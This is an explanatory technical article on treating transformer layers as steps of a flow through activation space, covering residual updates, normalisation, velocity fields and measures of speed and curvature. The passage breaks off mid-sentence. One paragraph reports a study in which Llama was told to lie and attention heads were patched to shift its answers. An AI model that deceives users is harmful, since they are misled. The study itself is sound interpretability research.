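# How hidden representations move through the layers of a transformer: velocity fields and flows in activation space

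## Hidden states, layers and the residual stream

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It represents each small piece of a text as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer changes this list a little, and the model uses the final version to predict the next piece of text. A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, so the successive versions trace a path through that space. We can study this path like that of a moving particle, with depth (the layer index) in place of time, and ask how fast the point moves and whether some rule assigns a velocity to every position it could occupy. Such a rule is called a velocity field.

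### Tokens, attention and the MLP

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a starting vector, $h_0$, in a table called the embedding matrix. Older models add a second vector for the token's position, whereas current ones typically add position information later, in the attention computation (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026). A stack of $L$ layers then turns $h_0$ into $h_1$, $h_1$ into $h_2$, and so on up to $h_L$. The vector for one token position after layer $l$ is its hidden state $h_l$, and the sequence from $h_0$ to $h_L$ in one run of the model is its trajectory. The model multiplies the last state by an unembedding matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

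*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) studies Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. One token's trajectory through this model consists of 33 points (counting $h_0$) in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Each layer has two parts, of which only attention lets one token's state affect another's. Attention multiplies every state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key measures how relevant the second token is to the first, and softmax turns these numbers into weights that add up to one. Attention then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by another matrix and passes the result to the first token. A layer runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel and adds up their outputs. In models that generate text, a mask sets the weights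 on later tokens to zero, so information moves only forwards through the text.

The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network), which works on each token separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to bring it back to the original length.

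### The residual update

Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there:

$$h_l' = h_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(h_l), \qquad h_{l+1} = h_l' + \mathrm{MLP}_l(h_l')$$

or, with both parts of the layer folded into one function,

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l).$$

The term $f_l(h_l)$ is the step that layer $l$ contributes. This step also depends on the other tokens' states through attention, which the notation omits, and that dependence complicates the definition of a velocity field. The function $f$ has a subscript because each layer has its own weights, so $f_5$ and $f_6$ have the same architecture but can do quite different things to the same vector.

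Adding up the steps gives $h_L = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + \dots + f_{L-1}(h_{L-1})$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and they describe layers as reading from it and writing to it. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. They also observe that the stream has no privileged basis, because rotating the whole space and the weight matrices to match would leave the outputs unchanged. Single coordinates therefore have no guaranteed meaning. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, which is one reason to describe the path by its geometry.

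Some recent models depart from this scheme. The two that DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese developer, presented in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keep several parallel streams for each token and mix them at every layer:

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l).$$

Here $X_l$ stacks the streams, $A_l$ combines them into one input for the layer, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output across them, and $B_l$ mixes the old streams with one another. The old state now passes through unchanged only if $B_l$ is the identity matrix. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not directly apply to models with several.

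### Layer normalisation

The equations above leave out one operation, as interpretability papers often do. Before attention or the MLP acts on a hidden state, most current models rescale it to a standard size. In the older form, LayerNorm, the model subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The newer RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root-mean-square:

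$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries and $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each of them, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. With $\gamma$ equal to one, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13). The length has gone and only the direction is left.

The effect of normalisation on a hidden state's path through the layers depends on where it is applied. The original transformer used Post-LN, $\mathrm{Norm}(h + f(h))$, which rescales the stream itself. GPT-2 popularised Pre-LN, $h + f(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$, and most later language models followed, as Raschka recounts in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (2025). Under Pre-LN, the attention or MLP computation receives a normalised copy of the stream, while the stream itself keeps its length. Two hidden states with the same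 direction but different lengths therefore receive the same addition, which changes the direction of the longer one less.

How much hidden states grow with depth depends on where normalisation is placed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, trained models of 400 million to 3.2 billion parameters with different placements and tracked the variance of the hidden states. The variance stayed roughly constant with depth under Post-LN but grew exponentially under Pre-LN once training was under way. Growth was closer to linear under a third arrangement, which they named Peri-LN and which normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer, $h + \mathrm{Norm}(f(\mathrm{Norm}(h)))$. Anyone who finds that hidden states "speed up" in the later layers of a Pre-LN model therefore has to check how much of the effect comes from this growth in scale.

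Kim and colleagues classify OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, as Peri-LN. But the formula in its technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), is $h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attention}(h))$, which does not normalise the input, so the length of the state can affect the step.

### Vector fields and Euler's method

A vector field attaches an arrow to every point of a space, like the wind arrows on a weather map. If the arrows are velocities, then a starting point is enough to determine a path, namely the one whose velocity at each moment equals the arrow at its current position. An ordinary differential equation (ODE) states exactly this:

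$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v(x, t), \qquad x(0) = x_0.$$

The arrows may change with time, hence the $t$. The motion of all starting points together is the flow of the field.

Few such equations have a solution that can be written down, so people compute approximate ones. The simplest way is Euler's method, which treats the velocity as constant for a short time $\Delta t$, moves the point in a straight line for that time, finds the velocity at the new point, and repeats.

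$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t \, v(x_k, t_k)$$

For example, the arrows of the field $v(x, y) = (-y, x)$ on the plane circle the origin anticlockwise. We start at (1, 0) and use $\Delta t = 0.5$.

| Step | Position | Velocity there | Displacement | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1) | (−0.25, 0.5) | (0.75, 1) |
| 3 | (0.75, 1) | (−1, 0.75) | (−0.5, 0.375) | (0.25, 1.375) |

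The exact path follows a circle of radius 1 and reaches about (0.07, 1.00) after the same time. Euler's path has spiralled out to a distance of 1.40 from the origin. With thirty steps, each a tenth as long, it ends at a distance of 1.04. The error shrinks with the step size, but coarse steps can give the computed path features that the field itself does not have, such as the steady outward growth here.

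With $\Delta t = 1$ and $f_l$ as the velocity at time $l$, Euler's formula becomes $h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$, which is the residual update. The velocity $v$ depends on time because each layer has its own weights. We can equally spread the $L$ layers over a total time $T$, so that each step lasts $T/L$ and the velocity is $f_l$ times $L/T$. A trained model does not determine $T$, so only relative speeds are meaningful.

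A residual update has exactly the form of an Euler step, but any function $g$ can be written this way, since $g(x) = x + (g(x) - x)$. Any sequence of vectors can therefore be written as a sequence of Euler steps. The analogy becomes informative when the steps are small and neighbouring layers do similar things. Whether trained layers approximate a differential equation in this way is an empirical question. For residual networks in general, *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) proves a bound on the gap between the network and the differential equation, and this bound does not vanish with depth if the layer functions change abruptly from one to the next.

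### Where the analogy came from

The idea of treating layers as steps in solving a differential equation began in image recognition, where residual networks had made it possible to train hundreds of layers. In *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, the mathematician Weinan E (2017) wrote the residual update as a discretised differential equation. He used this to explain the experimental finding that very deep residual networks train most easily when the old state passes through unchanged. E argued that a long chain of maps neither explodes nor dies out only if each map stays close to the identity, which a small time step guarantees. He added that numerical accuracy in solving the equation is not the primary concern, because the aim is to represent data.

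In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) built a network for the limit of ever more layers and ever smaller steps. The network specifies $dh/dt$ directly, and a standard ODE solver computes the path. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it reached a test error of 0.42% with 0.22 million parameters, against 0.41% for a residual network with 0.60 million. A smooth flow can evidently replace a stack of layers on an easy task, but this doesn't show that an ordinary stack of layers is a smooth flow, since it wasn't trained to be one.

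For transformers the step came a year later. Lu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*, pointed to two obstacles: the number of tokens varies from text to text, and a layer contains two unlike parts. They treated each token as a particle and gave it the equation

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F(x_i, [x_1, \dots, x_n], t) + G(x_i, t),$$

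in which $F$ is the influence of the other particles (attention) and $G$ is motion that ignores them (the MLP). A known numerical recipe for such sums takes an Euler step with $F$ alone and then, from the new position, one with $G$ alone. That is a transformer layer. A more accurate recipe takes half a step with $G$, a full step with $F$, and another half step with $G$, so they built a network with an MLP on either side of attention. With the same number of parameters, it did better than the standard transformer on translation and on language pretraining. This is encouraging, though weak as evidence that transformers solve an ODE. The new network learned new weights, so the two designs were never two solvers of one equation, and E's caveat applies.

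### Why interpretability researchers took it up

Interpretability is the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it relies on probes, small models trained to recover a given property from a hidden state, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The logit lens, a closely related method, applies the model's final readout to an intermediate layer to see which token it would predict there. Both methods describe what a representation contains at a given layer, but not how it changes from one layer to the next, which a velocity field would describe.

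*Analyzing Transformer Dynamics as Movement through Embedding Space* (Singh, 2023) already described a single vector moving through the layers. Fernando and Guitchounts came to the idea from neuroscience, where researchers had made progress by following the joint activity of many neurons over time. They argue that searching for small circuits inside language models risks repeating neuroscience's old mistake of looking for single neurons that each represent one concept.

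The two approaches can also share tools. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) corrected the logit lens by training an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed vector) for each layer and applying it before the readout. In two models with 32 billion parameters, the corrected lens ranked the model's eventual prediction first, out of a vocabulary of around 100,000, at about 20% of positions from the first layer. The plain logit lens almost never did so until near the last layer. They then used the maps to track how the location of predictive information in activation space changes with depth.

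### Principal components and variance explained

Hidden states with 4,096 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so most work on trajectories begins by reducing the number of dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads the most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance, which measures the squared distance of the points from their average. Fernando and Guitchounts pooled the hidden states of many texts, recorded at two places in each of the 32 layers, subtracted the overall average, and kept the first two components to plot the path in two dimensions. Two states that nearly coincide in such a plot may be far apart in the full space. When states grow with depth, the late layers also supply most of the variance and so largely determine the principal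 directions.

The same idea gives a score for predictions. $R^2$, the share of variance explained, is one minus the squared error of the predictions divided by the squared distance of the true values from their average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and on fresh data a bad model can score below that.

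For hidden states, $R^2$ depends heavily on what $y$ is. Suppose the states at some layer have a variance of 100, and the layer adds a step that is unrelated to the state and has a mean of zero and a variance of 5. The next states then have a variance of 105. Copying the previous state as the prediction uses no knowledge of the layer, but it gets an $R^2$ of $1 - 5/105$, or about 0.95. If $y$ is the step alone, copying amounts to predicting a step of zero, which gets an $R^2$ of 0.

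## What moves, and whether it has a velocity field

For any run of a transformer, we can record a token's hidden states and draw a line through them to get a trajectory. This requires no assumption about the model, so the existence of a trajectory is not evidence of any particular property of the model.

Saying that tokens follow a velocity field is a much stronger claim, because it means that two tokens at the same point and depth must take the same step. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) gives the textbook criterion that a system is deterministic if its current state alone fixes its future. A transformer meets this criterion if we count the states of all the tokens together as its state, but generally not if we count only the hidden state of a single token.

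### Why one token's state is not enough

The argument has three premises:

1. If single tokens have a velocity field, then the step a token takes at layer $l$ depends only on its own state $h_l$.
2. That step includes the output of attention, which draws on earlier tokens.
3. The states of the earlier tokens can differ between two texts even where the token's own state is the same.

It follows that one state can receive different steps in different texts, and a rule that has access only to $h_l$ cannot predict which. With a superscript for the token's place in the text, the full dependence is

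$$h^{i}_{l+1} = h^{i}_l + f_l\big(h^{i}_l;\; h^{1}_l, \dots, h^{i-1}_l\big).$$

*Transformers through the lens of support-preserving maps between measures* (2025) describes a transformer mathematically as a token-to-token map that depends on the preceding tokens.

Residual networks for image recognition don't have this problem, because they process one vector at a time. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) contrasts these networks, where every image follows the same field, with transformers, where the field each token follows depends on where all the tokens are.

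Each layer maps the joint configuration, meaning the states of all tokens at one depth, to exactly one new configuration. For a text of 1,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, the joint configuration is a point in a space of about 4.1 million dimensions. The velocity field on this space still changes from layer to layer.

The first token of a text is the only single token whose own state determines its step, because the mask prevents it from attending to any other token. This exception is of little use for studying language, since the first token has no context to process.

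### Two contexts, one point

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates, and a token is at (1, 0) in both context A and context B. The layer moves it by (0, 1) in context A and by (0, −1) in context B. Someone records many of these tokens, half from each context, and fits a velocity field using positions alone.

The average step at (1, 0) is (0, 0), so the fitted drift is zero and has an $R^2$ of 0 on the steps. Every real step is one unit up or down, so the fitted noise has a variance of 1 in the second coordinate and 0 in the first. From these numbers the token seems to jump at random, with no preferred direction, although the context determines both motions exactly.

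The fitted model would also generate the wrong states. If the noise is Gaussian, about 38% of simulated tokens land within half a unit of (1, 0), where no real token lands.

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) fitted a drift and a noise term to several language models. They write that the paths are deterministic, and that the noise appears because the fit uses only a token's position at a certain depth, while the model processes the whole prompt.

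The example holds exactly at the input of real models that add position information only in the attention computation. The word "bank" has the same $h_0$ in a text about rivers as in a text about loans. The first layer moves these identical points differently because attention averages over different earlier words.

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report something close to the earlier example. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same factual statements under two instructions, to answer honestly or to lie, and projected the hidden states onto three directions chosen to separate the conditions. The paths began close together and parted at around layer 9. For each instruction, they also computed a true-false direction over many statements by subtracting the average state for false statements from the average for true ones. The two directions were roughly parallel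 at first, then at right angles, and nearly opposite in the later layers.

Yang and colleagues also have evidence that attention causes the change. They took the average outputs of selected attention heads from the lying runs and inserted them into honest runs. Doing this for a handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the change in the model's answers, and the true-false direction turned too. The same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. However, the starting states in this experiment were similar but not identical, and a projection onto three directions can hide differences in the other 4,093 dimensions.

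### Does the state already contain the context?

One objection is that a real hidden state may take in enough of its context after a layer or two to determine its next step. In the worked example, the two tokens sit at (1, 1) and (1, −1) after one layer. Their positions now differ according to their contexts, so a field fitted at the next layer could give them different velocities.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that if training starts from random weights, the probability that any two different prompts give the same final state for their last token is zero. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. In the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families, the states were well separated at every layer.

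So beyond the embedding layer, the exact coincidence at (1, 0) is an idealisation. The last token's state identifies the whole prompt in principle, so a rule exists that takes each state the model reaches to the correct next step. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that this rule is smooth, and it could be a lookup table with one entry per prompt, which would be useless for predicting the motion of a new token.

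To estimate a velocity field from data, we need nearby points to have similar velocities. Suppose context A puts the token at (1, 0) and context B at (1, 0.001), with the same opposite steps as before. A field through both points exists, but its velocity must change by 2 units over a distance of 0.001. Any fit that averages over a larger neighbourhood gives a drift near zero, as if the points coincided. The useful question is therefore how much of the next step we can predict from a state with a realistic amount of data.

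### The objects that researchers follow

Whether the motion has a velocity field depends on which object's state is moving. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, counts three meanings of "a flow of token representations" in earlier work and adds a fourth. Each meaning refers to a different object, and a result about one may not hold for another.

**The last token of a prompt.** Sarfati and colleagues cut Thoreau's *Walden* into pieces of 50 tokens, ran thousands of them through a 24-layer version of GPT-2, and kept the last token's state after each layer. They chose the last token because the model predicts the next word from that token's final state alone. The model really computes this path, and it draws on the most context, since the last token can attend to every other token in the prompt.

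**The mean path of a vocabulary token.** To get the path for "dog", Quemy averages the hidden states, layer by layer, at every position in a large collection of texts where "dog" comes next. The path starts at an average of the words that precede it, such as "the" and "her", and no single token takes this path. Quemy averages because paths depend so much on context that nearly every one would be unique, which would leave little to analyze statistically. But averaging removes the part of the motion that context controls. In the worked example, the mean path stays at (1, 0) while every real token moves away from that point.

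The **joint configuration** of a text's tokens has a true velocity field, and mathematical work on transformers mostly uses this configuration. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the tokens with coupled differential equations, as Lu and colleagues did. Fitting such a field to a real model is hard because the configuration has millions of dimensions, and because a text of 50 tokens and a text of 51 are points in different spaces.

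**A probability distribution of states** can mean two things. Geshkovski and colleagues use the distribution of the tokens within one text. If attention ignores word order, a token's velocity depends only on where the tokens are in activation space, not on which is which, so the distribution determines how it will change. This doesn't carry over directly to models that generate text, because their attention mask makes order matter. Sarfati and colleagues instead consider the last-token states of many separate prompts, which don't interact, and write an equation for how their density changes with depth.

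Matching the distribution of hidden states at each layer is a weaker test of a model of the motion than predicting where individual tokens go, because a model can get the distribution right and still be wrong about every token. Suppose points are spread evenly around a circle, and at every position half of them move clockwise and half anticlockwise at the same speed. The density never changes and the average velocity is zero everywhere, so a velocity field of zero reproduces the distribution perfectly at all times, although every point is moving.

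### Attention as an outside input

There is a way to keep a single token as the object without pretending that its motion is random. Engineers often study systems that respond to an external signal, such as a motor whose speed depends on the voltage someone applies. The next state then depends on the current state and the input together. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, apply this idea to a transformer and call the result a controlled depth recurrence. They fix one token position, write $x_l$ for its hidden state and $u_l$ for the output of attention at that position, and get

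$$x_{l+1} = x_l + u_l + m_l(x_l + u_l),$$

where $m_l$ is the MLP together with the normalisation before it.

In the worked example with $m_l = 0$, context A supplies the input (0, 1) and context B supplies (0, −1). The same equation therefore takes the token from (1, 0) to (1, 1) in context A and to (1, −1) in context B. The difference between the two moves, which looked like noise, comes from these known inputs.

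However, this equation can't predict a whole path from its starting point. To apply it at layer 20, we need the output of attention at that layer, which requires running the full model on the full text. The equation describes how a token's representation changes given the output of attention.

The attention input depends partly on the token's own state, which supplies the query that decides which other tokens count, and the token can also attend to itself. Dhor and Chen acknowledge that treating attention as external is a convention, and they measured how well the token's state predicts the attention output in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base. A linear regression on a set of features of the state explained 8%, 22% and 16% of the variance in the attention output. In the single direction where state and attention output agreed best, however, the correlation was 0.82, 0.96 and 0.95.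 Most of the input therefore can't be predicted from the token's state, at least by this regression, but a few directions of it are nearly a function of that state.

The theorem on unique states helps little in practice. A hidden state may identify its entire prompt, but a regression on that state recovers less than a quarter of what attention adds next. A more flexible predictor might recover more.

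The convention also affects results. Dhor and Chen fit a linear model to the recurrence and study its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions at each layer. When they removed the part of the attention output that the state could predict and then fit the model, the eigenvalues shifted by 5.2 to 9.1 times the difference between two fits on separate halves of the data. They consider the choice between the two versions the sharpest open modelling question in their framework.

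Supplying the input removes the dependence on context, but the same measurements confirm that the rule still changes with depth, so a single field for all depths is a poor description. Dhor and Chen compared one linear model for all layers with a separate model for each layer, and tested both on new data. Separate models reduced the relative error from 0.433 to 0.263 in GPT-2 small, from 0.417 to 0.326 in Gemma-2-2B and from 0.291 to 0.244 in Qwen3-8B-Base.

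### Motion along other kinds of time

Papers with "trajectory", "flow" or "dynamics" in the title are often about something other than motion across layers. Readers are most likely to confuse this with motion across generated text. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token passes through the layers. Jaca and colleagues call one token's path through the layers a vertical trajectory. A horizontal trajectory follows the newest token's state at one fixed layer as the text grows. Most of their evidence for chaos concerns horizontal trajectories, so it doesn't establish that motion across layers is chaotic.

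Across layers, the model adds a step to the old state. The comparison with Euler's method does not carry over directly to motion across generated tokens, because the newest token starts from its own entry in the embedding matrix and no layer adds the difference between its state and the previous token's state. However, the model uses the same weights for every new token, and a text can run to thousands of tokens, while a vertical trajectory in Llama 3.1 8B stops after 33 points. Questions about long-run behaviour, such as whether paths settle into a repeating cycle, therefore make more sense across tokens.

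Chatbots usually draw the next token at random from the model's probabilities, so a noise term along the text can represent real chance. Across layers, it can only represent information that the fit left out.

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, use an equation with drift and noise much like the one for layers, but their $h(t)$ is the final-layer state at the end of each sentence, and $t$ counts sentences. They collected about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions from eight models. A single linear rule predicted the next state with an $R^2$ of about 0.51, and a model that switches between four linear rules reached about 0.68. These scores measure how predictable written reasoning is from one sentence to the next, so we can't compare them with scores for the steps between layers.

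Some methods for steering a model introduce an artificial time. Steering means altering hidden states during a run so that the model's output shows some desired property, usually by adding a fixed vector at one layer. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed vector with a trained velocity field $v(h, t, c)$, where $c$ describes the desired property in words. The method interrupts a Gemma model's run at layer 20, moves the hidden states along the field in three Euler steps, and passes the result to the next layer. The total time $T$ sets the steering strength. This velocity field exists by construction, but the motion takes place between two neighbouring layers and isn't direct evidence of how the unmodified model transforms hidden states from one layer to the next.

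Finally, "dynamics" may refer to training, which changes the weights and therefore each layer's field. During a single pass, the weights stay fixed and only the hidden states move. Barboni and colleagues treat both motions in one theory, with a separate time variable for each. Depth runs from 0 to 1 within a pass, while a gradient flow moves the weights towards lower error over training time. This does not imply that the hidden states also move downhill on some function as they pass through the layers.

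## Measuring the speed, turning and curvature of a path

A recorded path has a speed and a shape whether or not a velocity field lies behind it. We get both from the step $v_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$. With one layer as the unit of time, the speed at layer $l$ is the length of this step, and the speeds add up to the length of the path:

$$s_l = \lVert v_l \rVert, \qquad S = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} s_l.$$

Turning is more ambiguous, because a path contains two kinds of angle. There is the angle $\theta_l$ between successive states, as seen from the origin, and the angle $\phi_l$ between successive steps:

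$$\cos\theta_l = \frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l \rVert \, \lVert h_{l+1} \rVert}, \qquad \cos\phi_l = \frac{v_{l-1} \cdot v_l}{\lVert v_{l-1} \rVert \, \lVert v_l \rVert}.$$

Someone on a platform watching a train pass on a straight track must turn their head, although the train never turns. Here $\theta$ is the angle the head turns through, and $\phi$ is the angle the train turns through. Most papers report $\cos\theta$, the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

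Mathematical curvature is the turn per unit of distance, roughly $\kappa_l \approx \phi_l / s_l$, where $\phi_l$ is the turning angle in radians and $s_l$ is the step length. A path that turns by 30 degrees (0.52 radians) at every step has a curvature of about 0.52 if its steps have length 1, and about 0.052 if they have length 10. Many papers use "curvature" for the angle $\phi$ itself. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for a path from word to word within one layer, not a path through the layers.

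### Speed and angle can disagree

Suppose a state of length 10 grows to 11 without changing direction. Its speed is 1 and it does not turn. If a state of length 100 takes a step of length 5 at right angles to itself, its speed is 5, but it turns by only 2.9 degrees. The same step would turn a state of length 10 by 27 degrees.

He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, split each step into a part along the state and a part across it:

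$$v_l = \alpha_l h_l + v_l^{\perp}, \qquad \alpha_l = \frac{v_l \cdot h_l}{\lVert h_l \rVert^2}.$$

The first part only changes the length of the state, by a factor of $1 + \alpha_l$. As long as that factor is positive, the angle follows from

$$\tan\theta_l = \frac{\lVert v_l^{\perp} \rVert}{(1+\alpha_l)\lVert h_l \rVert}.$$

$\theta$ depends on the size of the sideways part of the step relative to the length of the state, while speed depends only on the total length of the step.

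*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that a single coordinate can grow very large without much effect on what the next layer computes, because Pre-LN layers receive only a normalised copy of the state.

He and colleagues rescaled the two parts in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Removing the sideways part of the attention steps raised perplexity by tens of thousands of points, and removing that of the MLP steps raised it by millions. These increases are not very surprising, because a sublayer without its sideways part can only stretch or shrink the state, so removing that part effectively switches the sublayer off. Rescaling the parallel part did much less damage, although the model broke down when the scaling factor for the MLP was outside the range from 0 to 1.

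### States get longer with depth

Srivastava and Kanan (2026) report in *LayerRoPE* that hidden states grow in magnitude in most current models, often by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the last layers. In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) found roughly exponential growth in most of the more than 30 trained models they examined. In untrained models, the states moved about the same distance at each layer.

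A hidden state can grow longer across layers without any learning. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1 and the state has a typical length of $\sqrt{l}$ after $l$ layers. As the state grows, each new vector turns it less, so the cosine similarity between successive states rises from 0.95 after ten layers to 0.99 after sixty.

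Speed can also rise while the direction of the state settles, even when the layers' updates are independent of each other. Suppose the $k$-th vector has length $\sqrt{k}$ and a random direction, so that in thousands of dimensions the vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. After ten steps the state has length 7.4, the next step has length 3.3, and the cosine similarity between the states before and after that step is 0.91. After sixty steps the state has length 42.8, the next step has length 7.8, and the similarity is 0.98.

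Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the steps and the states of Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. The states grew quickly and the steps more slowly, so the size of a step relative to its state dropped sharply around the middle of the network, then recovered in the last few layers. The steps also changed direction around the middle. They pointed slightly against the state through most of the first half and partly along it in the second, so part of the speed in late layers comes from the state getting longer. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports a similar late pattern in several other model families.

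One remedy is to divide each step by the length of its state. Another is to discard length altogether, as *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) does before comparing states from different layers.

### The speeding path of Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts ran 1,000 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the last token's state before attention and before the MLP in every layer, which gives 64 points per path, one for each sublayer. Speed was fairly constant at first and rose most steeply in the last third of the model. Cosine similarity also rose with depth. The MLP moved the state farther than attention did and turned it more.

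They take the combination as a sign that the model amplifies certain directions in its later layers. This may be true, and the alignment in the 70B model would be consistent with it. But random vectors of growing length produce the same combination, so speed and similarity alone cannot establish that the model amplifies particular directions. They did not report speed relative to the length of the state, which would have been the natural check.

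They also looked at single coordinates, which they call units. Across the 1,000 passages, the correlation between a unit's value at one sublayer and its value at the next was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and it rose in later layers. They found this continuity surprising because single coordinates have no guaranteed meaning, but the residual update alone explains much of it. If a layer adds a step that is uncorrelated with the state and has 56% of its variance, the correlation is still 0.8.

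Their most puzzling result is that mutual information dropped sharply in the early layers while the correlations were rising. Mutual information measures how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about another, including through nonlinear relations. For values with bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of $r$ guarantees mutual information of at least $-\tfrac12 \ln(1-r^2)$, which is 0.51 at a correlation of 0.8 and 1.16 at 0.95. If the drop is real, the earliest layers must have had a lot of nonlinear dependence that was then lost. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest something similar, that the model may be moving towards simpler, linear relations.

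The drop could also come from the estimate itself. Their printed formula sums probability densities without multiplying each by the area it covers. If the activations double in size, their joint density falls to a quarter at each corresponding point. A sum over a grid that stretches with the data would then also fall to a quarter, although the true mutual information stays the same. The activations were growing in the same layers where the estimate dropped. Whether this explains the drop depends on the grid, which they do not describe.

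### Do the coordinates rotate?

For each of the 4,096 coordinates, Fernando and Guitchounts plotted the activation $a_l$ on the horizontal axis and its gradient across sublayers on the vertical axis. They joined the points in order and added up the line's changes in direction. Coordinates made 10.74 full rotations on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. They compare the motion to "unstable periodic orbits", which are closed loops that nearby paths move away from.

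Plotting an activation's gradient against its value makes almost any series that rises and falls circle clockwise, whatever causes the changes. Above the horizontal axis, the gradient is positive, so the activation increases and the point moves right, while below the axis it moves left.

We can work out how much rotation to expect from noise. Let a coordinate change by an independent, bell-shaped random amount $d_l$ at each sublayer, and take the gradient in the usual way, as half the difference between the next value and the previous one. The line from one point of the plot to the next is then

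$$T_l = \left(d_l, \; \tfrac12 (d_{l+1} - d_{l-1})\right).$$

This vector swings past the vertical whenever $d$ changes sign, which happens half the time. The swing is anticlockwise only if

$$d_l d_{l+2} + d_{l+1} d_{l-1} > d_l^2 + d_{l+1}^2.$$

For given $d_l$ and $d_{l+1}$, the left side has a bell-shaped distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the right side. Averaging over all values gives a probability of $\tfrac12(1 - 1/\sqrt2)$, or about 0.15, for an anticlockwise swing and 0.85 for a clockwise one. The net rotation is 0.71 clockwise half-turns per swing, and so 0.177 full turns per sublayer. A path of 64 points has 62 changes of direction, so it makes 11.0 rotations in total.

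That is very close to the measured 10.74. The exact figure depends on how the gradient is computed. If it is the difference between each value and the next, noise gives about 8 rotations. The printed formula would also give clockwise turns a minus sign, so the reported number is presumably an absolute value. Even allowing for both details, the rotation count doesn't support the claim of periodic orbits, because random noise produces about as many rotations as the real coordinates.

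The shuffle can't distinguish real rotation from the artefact, because it removes both. If each point keeps its original gradient, every shuffled order is as likely as its reverse, and reversing an order reverses all its turns, so the average must be zero. If the activations are shuffled first and the gradients are then recomputed, the plot must rotate again, by about 15 turns for bell-shaped values. The reported zero fits the first procedure. A better control would be a random walk with steps of the same sizes as the real ones.

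The conference version of the study by Fernando and Guitchounts keeps the findings on speed, similarity and mutual information but leaves out the rotations.

### How straight is the path?

The length-to-chord ratio is the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. It is 1 for a straight path and larger for a winding one. If steps grow with depth, the last few layers account for most of both distances, so the ratio depends little on the shape of the early path.

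Aubry and colleagues avoid this problem with a line-shape score, which first gives every step length 1:

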